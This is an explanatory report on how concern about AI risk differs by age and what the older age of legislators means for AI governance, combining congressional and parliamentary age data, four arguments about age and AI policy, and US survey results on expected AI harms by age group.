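# Age differences in concern about AI risk, and what they mean for who governs AI

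## The people who govern AI and how old they are

AI governance is the laws, agency rules and company policies that limit what AI developers may build and how others may use it. Politicians, their staff, civil servants and the managers of a few companies write most of these rules. In surveys, younger and older people see AI differently, but which group worries more depends on the harm they are asked about, and the answers have changed quickly since 2021. In many countries, including the United States, legislators are considerably older than the people they represent. If concern about AI varies with age, this gap may matter for how AI is governed.

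An age gap in the polls would affect legislation only if legislators thought about AI roughly as other people their age do, and acted on those views even when their party or voters wanted something else. Legislators may not share their age group's views, since they hear from lobbyists and experts whom most people never meet. The reason for the gap would also matter. It could reflect people's stage of life (an age effect), when they grew up (a cohort effect), or a shift in everyone's opinion, with some groups surveyed earlier than others (a period effect).

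### Some terms

*Risk perception* is how likely and how bad a person judges a harm to be, which can differ greatly from how likely and bad it is. Someone who thinks AI will probably take her job within two years perceives a high risk, whether or not her employer plans to replace her. Survey questions often don't separate likelihood from severity, so a respondent who thinks fake videos are certain but fairly harmless and one who thinks human extinction is very unlikely but worse than anything else may both tick "somewhat concerned".

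*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An AI system helping a terrorist group make a virus that killed millions would count, but mass layoffs would not. Permanent loss of control counts even if nobody dies, because people could no longer correct whatever happened afterwards.

*Exposure* to AI can mean three things. A student who drafts essays with a chatbot is exposed through use. A translator is exposed through her job, because AI could do much of it, even if she has never opened a chatbot. A retired man who watches a television report about AI every week is exposed through hearing about it. A person can have one kind of exposure without the others, so a claim that "exposed people worry more" (or less) is unclear unless it specifies which kind.

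*Discounting* means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes. A government that discounts at 3 percent a year treats $100 of damage fifty years from now as equal to about $23 of damage today. It may do this because people in fifty years may be richer, so that a dollar matters less to them, or because the damage may never arrive. *Pure time preference* is discounting welfare only because it comes later. An official would show it by rating a death in 2080 as less bad than an equally certain death this year, purely because of the date.

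*Descriptive representation* is the degree to which officeholders resemble the public in traits such as age. If a third of a country's adults are 40 or under and so are a third of its members of parliament, descriptive representation for that age group is complete. It does not measure whose interests officeholders serve. A 70-year-old senator, for example, can spend a career working on student housing.

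### The United States Congress

When the current Congress, the 119th, opened on January 3, 2025, the median voting member of the House of Representatives was 57.5 years old and the median senator 64.7, according to Pew Research Center's *Age and generation in the 119th Congress* (2025). The averages were similar, at 57.9 for the House and 63.9 for the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress*. The House median has been between 57.5 and 58.9 at the start of each Congress since 2017. The Senate median rose from 62.4 in 2017 to 65.3 in 2023, then fell slightly after some of the oldest senators died or retired. Median age differs little by party; it is almost the same for House Democrats and House Republicans, and a year and a half higher for Senate Democrats than for Senate Republicans.

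The size of the age gap between Congress and the public depends on whether children are counted. The median American is about 39, but that figure includes children, who make up a little over a fifth of the population and can neither vote nor stand for office. The median adult is somewhere in the late forties. The median House member is about ten years older than that, and the median senator about seventeen years older. Counting children widens the gaps to about eighteen and twenty-six years. Part of the gap with adults comes from the Constitution, which sets a minimum age of 25 for the House and 30 for the Senate.

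A quarter of the members of Congress are over 70, according to Roll Call's *Congress’ wide age gap comes into focus* (2026). They are likely to have more than a quarter of the influence, because Congress rewards long service. James Curry, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, told Roll Call that the longer members stay, the better their chances of chairing a committee or joining the party leadership. Charles Grassley of Iowa, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, turned 93 in September 2026 (Dent and Merica, *Congress is getting older, and Americans aren't happy*, 2026). President Donald Trump, who can sign or veto whatever Congress passes, is 80. The median age of all members therefore probably understates the age of those with the most say over a given bill, though it is hard to tell by how much from a few prominent cases.

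In November 2026, voters elected an unusually large class of newcomers to Congress. Green and Hunter (2026), in *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction*, count 102 new House members and 21 new senators. Radcliffe and Marriner (2026), in *How “wave babies” took over Congress*, count at least 109 new House members, with a few races still undecided. Green and Hunter don't give the newcomers' ages, and Pew calculates its medians as of the day a Congress opens, which for the new one is in January 2027.

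The previous class gives some idea of what to expect. The 61 people who first entered the House after the 2024 election had a median age of 50.2, and 48 of them were younger than the chamber's median. Eleven new senators had a median age of 53.9. Newcomers to Congress are thus typically younger than their colleagues but a few years older than the median adult. Ages in the new class also vary widely. *How one freshman photo defines the new Congress* (McFall, 2026) describes a picture from the House orientation in which Melat Kiros of Colorado, aged 29, stands with Paul LePage, a former governor of Maine, aged 78.

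The incoming Senate will be less than a year younger, on average, than the current one was when it opened, according to a New York Times estimate quoted in Political Wire's *The Senate's Average Age Barely Budges* (2026). The average changes little despite high turnover and newcomers such as James Talarico of Texas, who is 37, and Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, who is 42, because the senators who stay have aged. If, for example, eighty of the hundred senators stay, each is two years older than at the last opening day, which adds 1.6 years to the Senate's average age. To offset that, the twenty newcomers must be, on average, eight years younger than the people they replace were two years ago. Each further year of difference lowers the Senate's average by only a fifth of a year.

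### Other parliaments

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, publishes a count of young members every two years. The latest edition, *Youth participation in national parliaments* (Joshi, 2026), covers 210 chambers in 155 countries, with data up to July 31, 2025. Members aged 30 and under hold 2.8 percent of seats worldwide, and members aged 40 and under hold 19.0 percent. The share held by members aged 30 and under rose with every edition from 2014, when it was 1.6 percent, to 2023, but did not change between 2023 and 2025. The share held by members aged 40 and under was 12.9 percent in 2014 and has risen only 0.2 percentage points since 2023.

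Joshi compares the 2.8 percent with the half of the world's population that is 30 or under. Like the American median, that figure includes children, who make up most of that half. A fairer comparison is with people aged 18 to 30, who are nearly 20 percent of the world's population. Young adults still hold only about a seventh of the seats that their share of the population would suggest, and rather less than a seventh of what their share of adults would suggest.

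The report also has a score that deals with this problem by comparing an age group's share of seats with its share of the adult population. A score of 100 means the two shares are equal. The figures below cover some large democracies, with members' ages taken at the most recent election in the data.

| Chamber (election) | 30 and under | 40 and under | Score for ages 18–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Bundestag (2025) | 6.7% | 30.6% | 94.8 |
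| France, National Assembly (2024) | 5.4% | 27.9% | 81.6 |
| United Kingdom, House of Commons (2024) | 3.8% | 27.3% | 73.7 |
| Japan, House of Representatives (2024) | 0.9% | 7.7% | 28.5 |
| United States, House of Representatives (2024) | 0.2% | 8.3% | 20.9 |
| India, House of the People (2024) | 1.3% | 9.6% | 17.4 |
| South Korea, National Assembly (2024) | 0.0% | 5.7% | 16.7 |
| United States, Senate (2024) | 0.0% | 2.0% | 5.0 |

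The score is useful because it accounts for how young a country's adults are. India's lower house has a larger share of members under 41 than the American one, but it scores lower because a much larger share of India's adults are young. Germany is close to parity, and a few parliaments score above it. In Ukraine, 46.3 percent of members were 40 or under after the 2019 election. Its score is 130.5, so older adults are underrepresented there.

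The smallest percentages are less reliable than the shares for members aged 40 and under. In a chamber of 435, 0.2 percent is one person, but Pew's list for January 2025 has two House members who were 30 or under, Maxwell Frost of Florida and Brandon Gill of Texas, who was about a month short of 31. When the count is this small, a single birthday or a different counting date can double the percentage.

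Upper chambers are older nearly everywhere. Members aged 40 and under hold 21.4 percent of seats in single and lower chambers but 6.3 percent in upper ones, and about three quarters of upper chambers have no members aged 30 or under. Young members are rare partly because roughly 70 percent of all chambers set a higher minimum age for members than for voters. Electoral systems also seem to matter. Joshi cites research finding that countries that elect several members per district by proportional representation have more young members than countries that elect one. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Britain's House of Commons and the US House are both elected from single-member districts, yet the Commons has more than three times the share of members aged 40 and under.

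Young members also leave sooner. In a sample of 38 chambers, about half of members aged 40 and under kept their seats through the most recent election or renewal, compared with three quarters of all members. A parliament can therefore gain many young members at each election without getting much younger.

The ranking of lower chambers leaves out China and the European Parliament, which both matter a great deal for AI. The European Parliament passed the European Union's AI Act in 2024, but it is not a national parliament.

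### Staff, officials and company heads

Congressional staff do much of the work of drafting bills, preparing hearings and summarising evidence, and they are young. LegiStorm, a company that tracks members of Congress and their staff, counted 11,309 House staffers in December 2024, with an average age of 32 (*Congress By the Numbers*, 2024). The House's own survey, the *2019 Compensation and Diversity Study Report* (2019), found that 53.3 percent of House employees were under 32, with the youngest workforce in the members' own offices. Employees had worked at the House for 5.5 years on average and had held their current position for about three.

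The typical House member is about 25 years older than the typical House staffer, and staff are further below the median adult age than members are above it. Whether the House counts as old or young on AI therefore depends on how much influence over a bill belongs to members and how much to the staff who explain the technology to them. Staff cannot vote, and members can overrule them. But AI is a technical subject that many members have never worked in, so staff advice may count for more there than on, say, pensions.

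These counts exclude the civil servants who test AI models or enforce AI rules, such as those at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute or the European Commission's AI Office. These officials make many of the technical judgements that a statute leaves open, and their ages may differ from those of legislators or congressional staff.

AI companies also govern AI, because they decide what to train, what to release and under which safeguards, often before any law applies. Among the best-known founders, Sam Altman of OpenAI turned 41 in 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic turned 43, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind (now part of Google) turned 50, and Elon Musk of xAI turned 55. All four are younger than the median member of the House, Altman by more than a decade. But four famous founders are not a sample of the industry's leadership, and founders may be younger than the boards and investors they answer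 to.

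## Four positions on whether age should matter in governing AI

The age gap between legislators and the public could matter in two ways. Older officials might make different decisions about AI than younger ones would, or they might make much the same decisions but treat younger people unfairly by giving them so little part in making them. Four positions cover most of the disagreement. Hardly anyone states one in full, so the numbered versions here supply some missing steps. Evidence could support or undermine the factual premises, but no survey can settle the moral premises, which concern what people should do or may fairly expect.

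### Older officials will not live with the results

The general charge against older leaders predates the debate about AI. Samuel Moyn, a professor of law and history at Yale, writes in *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’* (2026), an excerpt from his book *Gerontocracy in America*, that "gerontocracies are prone to let long-term problems fester and worsen". He thinks this happens because people near the end of life find it appealing to put off a looming catastrophe. His examples are public debt and climate change. Janan Ganesh of the Financial Times, quoted in Barbara Kellerman's *No Country for Old Men?*, blames incentives, because aged leaders "won't have decades of retirement" in which to suffer for a disastrous act.

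Moyn and Ganesh both think old age affects how leaders behave, but Moyn expects old leaders to delay decisions, while Ganesh expects them to rush to secure a legacy. In AI policy, an old committee chair might never schedule a vote on safety rules, or an old president might race to build the most powerful system before a rival country does. In either case, the people who outlive these leaders would be left with the risk.

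Politicians in both parties have complained that aging leaders are unprepared for AI. In September 2026 Jon Ossoff, a 39-year-old Democratic senator from Georgia, told a rally that "an ancient establishment, barely capable of email, sleepwalks into a technological revolution" (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). Days later Rohan Patel (2026) asked in *The Democratic Party Has a Death Problem*, "can regulating AI wait for the gerontocracy to catch up?" Patel, who runs Majority Democrats, a group that wants new leaders in the party, blames the Democrats' habit of giving the top committee posts to their longest-serving members. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, joked that the Senate's median age was "about 142" and added, "This is not a tech-savvy group" (Nextgov, 2023, *Congress ‘doesn’t know what the hell it’s doing’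 in AI regulation*).

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the worst effects of badly governed AI will arrive decades after the decisions that allow them. (Factual)
2. Officials in their seventies and eighties will probably be dead by then. (Factual)
3. People give less weight to results they won't live to see, and holding public office doesn't cure them of it. (Factual)
4. Officials should give a harm to the public the same weight whether or not they will be alive for it. (Moral)

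Conclusion: older officials will give AI's long-run dangers too little weight, and a younger legislature would, other things equal, give them more.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, and the politicians offer little support for it. Ossoff, Patel and Cruz complain that older lawmakers don't understand the technology. Younger people can have that fault too, and it is different from not caring about the future, since an 80-year-old can understand AI well and still not care what it does in 2060. Other critics point to illness and death in office, which are reasons to doubt that some older members can do the job at all, on any subject. The Brennan Center's *Age Limits Would Strengthen Congress* (2026) describes an 81-year-old House member who missed months of votes while living in an assisted living facility. Lindsey Graham was the sixth member over 65 to die during the current term,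 according to Northeastern's *As Congress ages, experts debate the risks of America’s political ‘gerontocracy’*.

Unfamiliarity with AI may not even lead lawmakers to neglect its risks. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026), more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or rarely used AI. Roger Wicker, 75, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". A Republican senator, speaking anonymously, said that low use had given several colleagues a knee-jerk dislike of AI. Frank Pallone, 74, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, doesn't think he has ever used it, and he calls it a "dangerous technology" that Congress needs to rein in. If these cases are typical, older lawmakers' unfamiliarity with AI makes them, if anything, too cautious.

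Premises 1 and 2 also depend on when the harm comes. An American aged 75 can expect to live about another twelve years, so a senator of that age who thinks AI could escape human control within five years has good reason to expect to be alive then. The argument is therefore stronger for slow harms, such as a gradual loss of human control over institutions, than for a sudden catastrophe soon.

### Age matters little beside party, money and expertise

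Remaining lifespan can't explain why Bernie Sanders, who is 85, and Donald Trump, who is 80, disagree about AI, but party might. In September 2026 Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). His partner in the House, Greg Casar, is 37. That same month Trump called warnings of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" and said that he was the only guardrail AI needed. Colvin cites polls in which Democrats have become more alarmed about AI over the last few years and Republicans less so.

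People who think age is a distraction would fill in the argument like this:

1. An official's position on AI depends mostly on party, the next election, donors and expert advice. (Factual)
2. These influences act on younger and older officials in much the same way. (Factual)
3. Officials can learn what they need to know about AI at any age. (Factual)
4. Voters may choose an old representative if they want one, and overriding their choice takes strong evidence that age does harm. (Moral)

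Conclusion: people who want better AI laws should work on parties, campaign money and expert staff, and leave age alone.

The best-known case of money's influence is Alex Bores, a New York state legislator in his mid-thirties who championed an AI safety bill. AI companies spent millions to defeat him when he ran for Congress in 2026, and he lost the primary. Colvin writes that some candidates in local races now fear the same treatment, and that AI comes up less in those races than among presidential hopefuls. Youth didn't protect Bores from the influence of money, and it wouldn't protect a candidate who decided to keep quiet because of it. The case doesn't show how much donors influence members already in office, and money can't have been the only factor in the primary.

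Elections push politicians of all ages to focus on the near term. A House member faces voters every two years, so a harm expected in 2045 is many elections away whether the member is 35 or 75. But the younger member may hope to be a senator or president by 2045, and might then have to answer for the harm. This makes Premise 2 a little too strong.

Critics of gerontocracy concede part of the case. Moyn writes that electing young politicians might change nothing in a country where older people dominate both the electorate and the ranks of the rich. Patel's favourite example of generational change is Luke Bronin, a former mayor of Hartford who beat the 78-year-old Representative John Larson in a Connecticut primary. Bronin didn't dispute that he agreed with Larson on many issues. If the two would vote the same way on an AI bill, replacing Larson with Bronin lowers the average age of the House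 but changes little else. The British writer Kenan Malik (2024) goes further in *The rule of the old*, arguing that the issues are primarily ones "of class and power" and that old leaders are a symptom of entrenched wealth.

The main dispute about expertise is whether lawmakers need to use AI themselves. Tim Kaine, a 68-year-old senator, told Otterbein and colleagues that he has read a lot about AI and doesn't need to use it to legislate. Pallone compared AI with heroin, which people can see needs regulating without having taken it. The analogy is only partly convincing, because the dangers of heroin are well known and don't change every few months. But even if personal use matters, age is a poor guide to who uses AI. John Hickenlooper, 74, says he uses it "for everything", and Don Beyer, 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. House Speaker Mike Johnson, 54,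 said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) would rather give every member better advice by rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, the in-house research body that Congress lost in 1995.

The remaining premise is the moral one about voters' choice. In the interview *Samuel Moyn on Why Old People Are Ruining America*, Yascha Mounk points out that Democrats "freely chose" Joe Biden in 2020 over many younger rivals. Moyn answers that voters choose within a system that favours incumbents and rewards candidates who appeal to donors, most of whom are old. The Constitution also sets no maximum age for federal office. Moyn has a point about open seats and safe districts, but it's hard to see how it applies when a younger candidate on the ballot has plenty of money and attention.

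Massachusetts had such a contest in September 2026. Seth Moulton, 47, challenged Senator Ed Markey, 80, for the Democratic nomination, mainly over his age. According to ABC News' *Moulton says Sen. Markey, 80, is too old for another term* (2026), when a debate moderator asked Markey whether he used tools such as Claude or ChatGPT, he said he used "whatever is inside of my iPhone or my iPad". An 18-year-old Moulton supporter called Markey clueless. Matt Kelly, who leads a college Democratic group in Lowell, agreed that the answer was poor but still supported Markey, because he was pushing to regulate data centres and a company wanted to build one nearby. Other young Markey supporters valued his fifty-year record, which let them check what he had stood for before it was popular.

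### Younger people deserve a larger say

Sneha Revanur was a teenager when she founded Encode, a youth group that lobbies for AI regulation. She told TIME that "it's our generation that's going to inherit the impacts" of AI. She told Techstrong, a technology news outlet, that this was true both of present harms, such as revenge porn in schools, and of catastrophes that haven't happened. *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), published shortly before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sets out 22 goals for governments and companies. The activists who wrote it, all aged 22 or under, gave as their reason that "we have the greatest stake in what happens next," a line Encode reproduces on its website.

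Their claim could survive even if every older official were wise and far-sighted:

1. Younger people will live with the results of today's AI decisions for longer than older people will. (Factual)
2. The more a decision affects someone, the more say that person should have in it. (Moral)
3. Younger people now have less say over AI than older people do. (Factual)
4. A good decision by others doesn't make up for having had no say. (Moral)

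Conclusion: younger people should have more say over AI than they have now, even if older officials decide well.

Because of premise 4, this argument applies even when decisions turn out well. If parents move the family abroad without asking their 17-year-old daughter, she can fairly object even if she ends up happier there. Moyn takes a similar view of politics in general. He told Mounk that the risks of cognitive decline and death in office matter far less than "representational fairness", and that very few people in their thirties and forties hold significant federal posts.

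Elections provide good support for premise 3. Moyn puts the median age of Americans who vote at about 52, rising to 55 or 56 outside presidential contests and 65 in primaries. AI companies are a partial exception. Mounk observes that many people in their thirties in Silicon Valley have about as much power as anyone ever has. But a 35-year-old executive doesn't represent other 35-year-olds, who didn't choose her and can't remove her, so her power doesn't give them more say.

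Premise 2 is the hardest to defend. It depends on how much a decision affects someone, and length of life is only one part of that. A 78-year-old with early Alzheimer's disease may have more at stake in the next five years of AI-assisted drug research than a healthy student does. Taken literally, the premise would also give the largest say to infants and people not yet born. Supporters can avoid some of these problems by asking only for an equal share. In most of the large democracies compared earlier, adults aged 40 and under hold fewer seats than their share of the adult population, and ordinary political equality is enough to justify closing that gap. The Brennan Center's case for a maximum age appeals to representation in this way. Only a demand for more than an equal share needs premise 2, and that demand has drawn the sharpest criticism. In its review of Moyn's book, Washington Monthly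 (2026) accuses him of believing that "certain people are entitled to more rights than others".

Youth groups want different amounts of power. Ten organisations, led by Encode, asked congressional leaders and the White House to put more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards. The EY Foundation's *Don't Build AI Without Us*, a manifesto by young people in Britain, calls for AI "designed with those who will live with its consequences". Dan Lawes, in *The Future Report*, objects to treating AI as something that companies build, governments regulate and young people merely adapt to. Google published his essay on its blog, which suggests that AI developers don't find requests for consultation very threatening. *An Open Letter to Old People*, in the New Zealand student magazine Nexus, goes much further and argues that the scale of AI's integration into the world "should be the choice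 of young people". Giving the whole decision to one age group conflicts with political equality, whereas advisory seats hardly do because they carry no vote.

Giving younger people more say wouldn't necessarily produce younger officials. The High School Democrats and the College Democrats of America both endorsed Markey. If young voters had more power and used it to keep an 80-year-old in the Senate, they would have the influence that the argument from their stake supports, but descriptive representation wouldn't improve.

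### A shorter life may favour faster AI, or more caution

A selfish 80-year-old might gain decades of life from AI if it led quickly to treatments for the diseases of old age, whereas she has little to gain from global warming beyond some years of cheaper fuel. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The surgeons might improve if the patient waits, but the patient might die first. Bostrom concludes that people who are old or sick, other things equal, "should prefer earlier AGI launch dates". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

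1. If advanced AI goes well, it will bring medical progress that greatly extends healthy life. (Factual)
2. Delay makes older people likelier than younger people to die before that happens. (Factual)
3. People may reasonably give great weight to their own survival when they judge AI policy. (Moral)

One position is that older people have reason to accept a higher risk of an AI catastrophe than younger people do, in exchange for getting advanced AI sooner.

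This argument doesn't require anyone to discount the future. A woman of 80 who values a year of life in 2060 as highly as a year now has more reason to want the treatments that would get her there than if she valued it less. The argument also applies more strongly to some older people than to others. Someone who expects such treatments in 2050 but doesn't expect to live to 2040 gains nothing if they arrive two years early. People who think they would otherwise just miss the treatments have the strongest motive for speed.

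In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world to continue. Bostrom agreed there that people have such wishes and said he wouldn't defend his narrow standpoint as the correct one, only as one part of a more complex view. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in a reply titled *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. At that age, self-interest can favor either speeding AI up or slowing it down, depending on how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is.

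The critics' point about children supports an opposite conclusion about older people:

1. Older people have fewer years of their own to gain or lose. (Factual)
2. Many of them care a great deal about children, grandchildren, or causes and institutions that will outlast them. (Factual)
3. An ordinary death leaves those people and projects in place, and human extinction would not. (Factual)
4. It is reasonable to care about what happens after one's death. (Moral)

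Older people may accept less risk of catastrophe than younger people do, because more of what they value lies beyond their own lives.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a general form of this idea, that individuals may tolerate a risk of their own death that humanity shouldn't tolerate for itself, because people have descendants who survive them. That holds for parents of any age. The conclusion about older people also requires the legacy motive to grow stronger, or at least not weaken, as the selfish stake in the future shrinks. That may be true of a grandmother of six but not of a man with no close family.

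The same person can have both motives. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), support for developing AI rose slightly with age. This fits Bostrom's argument, but it also fits many others, such as that older respondents expect AI to disrupt their lives less. The public's motives may not affect the outcome much anyway. *The Economics of p(doom)* warns that a few political leaders and company heads will probably decide whether to deploy very powerful AI, and that their careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk.

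### Where the positions part

Five questions divide the people who hold these views:

1. Do younger people worry more about AI? The claim that they deserve more say doesn't depend on it, since a decision can affect people who aren't worried about it. It matters a lot to anyone who hopes that younger decision-makers would be more careful. If younger people worried more about jobs and less about catastrophe, for example, giving them more power could bring stricter labour rules and looser safety rules.

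2. If they do, why? With an age effect, today's young people may have lost their concern by the time they chair committees. With a cohort effect they will carry it into office, and the legislature will change as they replace older members. With a period effect opinion shifts at every age, and replacing older members does little.

3. Does a short remaining life make people discount the future? Moyn's charge fails without some effect of this kind. Bostrom's argument works without it, and the legacy motive pushes the other way. These forces could cancel out, so a survey that found no average difference between old and young wouldn't prove that remaining lifespan is irrelevant.

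4. Do older officeholders act differently? Sanders and Trump show that age doesn't determine an official's view of AI, but two famous men can't show whether it has a smaller influence. A fair test would compare older and younger officials from the same party with similar voters. There are still few recorded votes on advanced AI, so most of the evidence has to come from other long-run problems.

5. Do the arguments from climate policy transfer? Youth groups working on AI have drawn comparisons with the young climate movement, and Moyn's charge uses climate change as a main example. Warming does most of its damage slowly, and older people would gain little from more of it. AI might do its worst within a decade, when most of today's legislators would still be alive. It might also save the lives of older people who would die during a long pause, and in that case fairness between generations would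 not be a reason only for caution.

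## Whether younger people expect more harm from AI in work and daily life

Older Americans used to be clearly more uneasy about AI than younger ones, but that changed between 2024 and 2026, and adults under 30 are now about as uneasy as people over 65. When pollsters ask for predictions, such as what AI will do to society, the youngest adults are usually the most pessimistic. In most other countries with comparable data, older people looked more worried in 2025, but this is based on a single question about how people feel.

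### How Americans feel about AI in daily life

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they feel about the growing role of AI in everyday life. They can answer that they are mainly concerned, mainly excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age up to the survey of June 22–28, 2026, which had 3,488 respondents. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

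| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Oldest minus youngest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 12 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 16 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 19 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 20 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 9 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 4 |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in all four age groups. Since then, it has risen another 13 points among adults under 30, barely changed among those 65 and over, and fallen 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, who are now the least concerned group. The median member of the House of Representatives is in that age range, so assuming that older people worry more would be a poor way to predict Congress's views, even if its members thought exactly like others their age.

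Among adults under 30, 55 percent are more concerned than excited, compared with 59 percent of those 65 and over. McClain and Park treat these shares as equal, since a difference that small could be chance. But 11 percent of the younger group are more excited than concerned, against 4 percent of the older group. The concerned therefore outnumber the excited by 44 points among the youngest adults and 55 points among the oldest. In 2021 those gaps were 6 and 32 points. By this measure older Americans are still more concerned than younger ones, but the difference between them has shrunk from 26 points to 11.

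Quinnipiac University asked about concern and excitement separately in telephone interviews with 1,397 adults on March 19–23, 2026. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 78 percent of Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008) and 82 percent of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964) were very or somewhat concerned about AI. About a third of each generation was excited. These results also suggest that the general feeling about AI now differs little between people in their twenties and people in their sixties and seventies.

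### What people expect over the next twenty years

Pew found a different pattern in February 2026, when it asked 5,119 adults whether AI would affect society positively or negatively over the next 20 years. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48 percent of adults under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 35 percent of those 65 and over. Adults under 30 were also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally (37 percent against 28 percent).

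Older people look most worried on the daily-life question and younger people on the 20-year question, partly because the questions measure different things. The daily-life question compares concern with excitement, so a retired woman who is slightly uneasy about AI and not at all excited counts as "more concerned than excited". A student who fears for his career but enjoys using a chatbot may answer "equally", even if his fear is much stronger than her unease. The 20-year question requires a forecast. A 70-year-old can dislike AI in her search results today without expecting it to have made the country worse by 2046.

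The answer options also differ. Pew offered "not sure" on the 20-year question, and 21 percent of the oldest group chose it, compared with 8 percent of the youngest. On the daily-life question, nearly everyone picked one of the three feelings. Older people without a firm view are therefore not counted as "negative" on the first question but have to choose a feeling on the second.

The gap between younger and older adults falls from 13 points to about 8 when only those who gave an opinion on AI's effect on society are counted. Of every 100 adults under 30, 92 gave an opinion, and 48 of those 92, or 52 percent, expected the effect to be negative. Of every 100 adults aged 65 and over, 79 gave an opinion, and 35 of those 79, or 44 percent, expected a negative effect.

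| Age | Negative (all respondents) | Not sure | Negative (those with an opinion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 8% | 52% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 12% | 44% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 12% | 43% |
| 65+ | 35% | 21% | 44% |

After this adjustment, the three older groups are almost identical, and only adults under 30 still differ from the rest. On the personal question, where 29 percent of the oldest group were unsure, the same adjustment cuts a 9-point gap to about 3 points.

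Excluding people who are unsure assumes that they would split the same way as everyone else if pressed, and it can reverse the order of the groups. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, 55 percent of Generation Z said more harm, against 48 percent of people born before 1946. But 30 percent of the oldest group gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, 60 percent of Generation Z and 69 percent of the oldest group said more harm. The oldest group in the poll is probably small, so its figures are rough, but the example shows why a gap of a few points between young and old means little without the "not sure" figures.

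The youngest adults were also more pessimistic about the future than the oldest in a second survey. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults what impact AI would have on the United States over the next 10 years. Forty-seven percent of those under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. Few people in either group were unsure, and excluding them leaves the gap at about 17 points.

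### Which harms divide the ages

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also has the most detailed results on separate harms. Annenberg surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 adults, nearly all of them the same people, between June 16 and July 19. It asked "what type of impact do you think artificial intelligence (AI) will have" over the next 10 years on 13 areas of life, with seven areas in the first survey and six in the second. The table gives the percentage in each age group who expected a somewhat or very negative impact.

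| Area | Wave | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Youngest minus oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Summer | 67 | 53 | 41 | 35 | 32 |
| Household utility costs | Spring | 53 | 43 | 31 | 25 | 28 |
| Education and skills | Summer | 51 | 44 | 37 | 29 | 22 |
| Creative arts | Spring | 53 | 50 | 38 | 32 | 21 |
| Accuracy of online news | Summer | 63 | 52 | 51 | 43 | 20 |
| Employment and jobs | Summer | 69 | 57 | 60 | 50 | 19 |
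| Medical research | Spring | 25 | 19 | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| The economy | Spring | 45 | 44 | 32 | 29 | 16 |
| Government services | Spring | 36 | 39 | 23 | 22 | 14 |
| Mental health | Spring | 53 | 55 | 40 | 41 | 12 |
| Competition with China | Spring | 45 | 44 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| Children's safety online | Summer | 66 | 60 | 63 | 57 | 9 |
| Privacy and data security | Summer | 72 | 72 | 68 | 64 | 8 |

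Each wave included just over 200 people under 30 and just under 300 aged 65 and over. With groups this small, and allowing for the survey's weighting, a gap between the youngest and oldest needs to be larger than roughly 11 points to be unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps on privacy, children's safety and China are smaller than that. Privacy and children's safety are also the two areas where the most Americans expect harm, so the age groups come closest to agreeing on some of the most widespread fears.

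Among the youngest people, 69 percent expect AI to harm jobs, compared with 50 percent of the oldest. Pessimism doesn't decline steadily with age, since people aged 50 to 64 are slightly more pessimistic than those aged 30 to 49. The gap between the youngest and oldest is about as large for the accuracy of news. Excluding people who are unsure narrows both gaps to around 16 points.

Younger and older adults differ most on whether AI will harm the environment, with a gap of 32 points, probably because of the electricity and water that data centres use. Seventy percent of adults under 30 oppose new data centres in their area, compared with 57 percent of those 65 and over. Party alone can't explain the 32-point gap. Young Americans lean Democratic, and 58 percent of Democrats expect AI to harm the environment, compared with 37 percent of Republicans. But even if all younger adults were Democrats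 and all older adults were Republicans, this difference between the parties would produce a gap of only 21 points.

Medicine is the one area where every age group expects more good than harm. People 65 and over are the most hopeful, with 63 percent expecting a positive effect on medical research, compared with 43 percent of the youngest group. This fits Bostrom's argument that older people have more to gain from faster AI, but it is weak evidence because older people are less negative than the youngest in all 13 areas, including those where they have no special stake.

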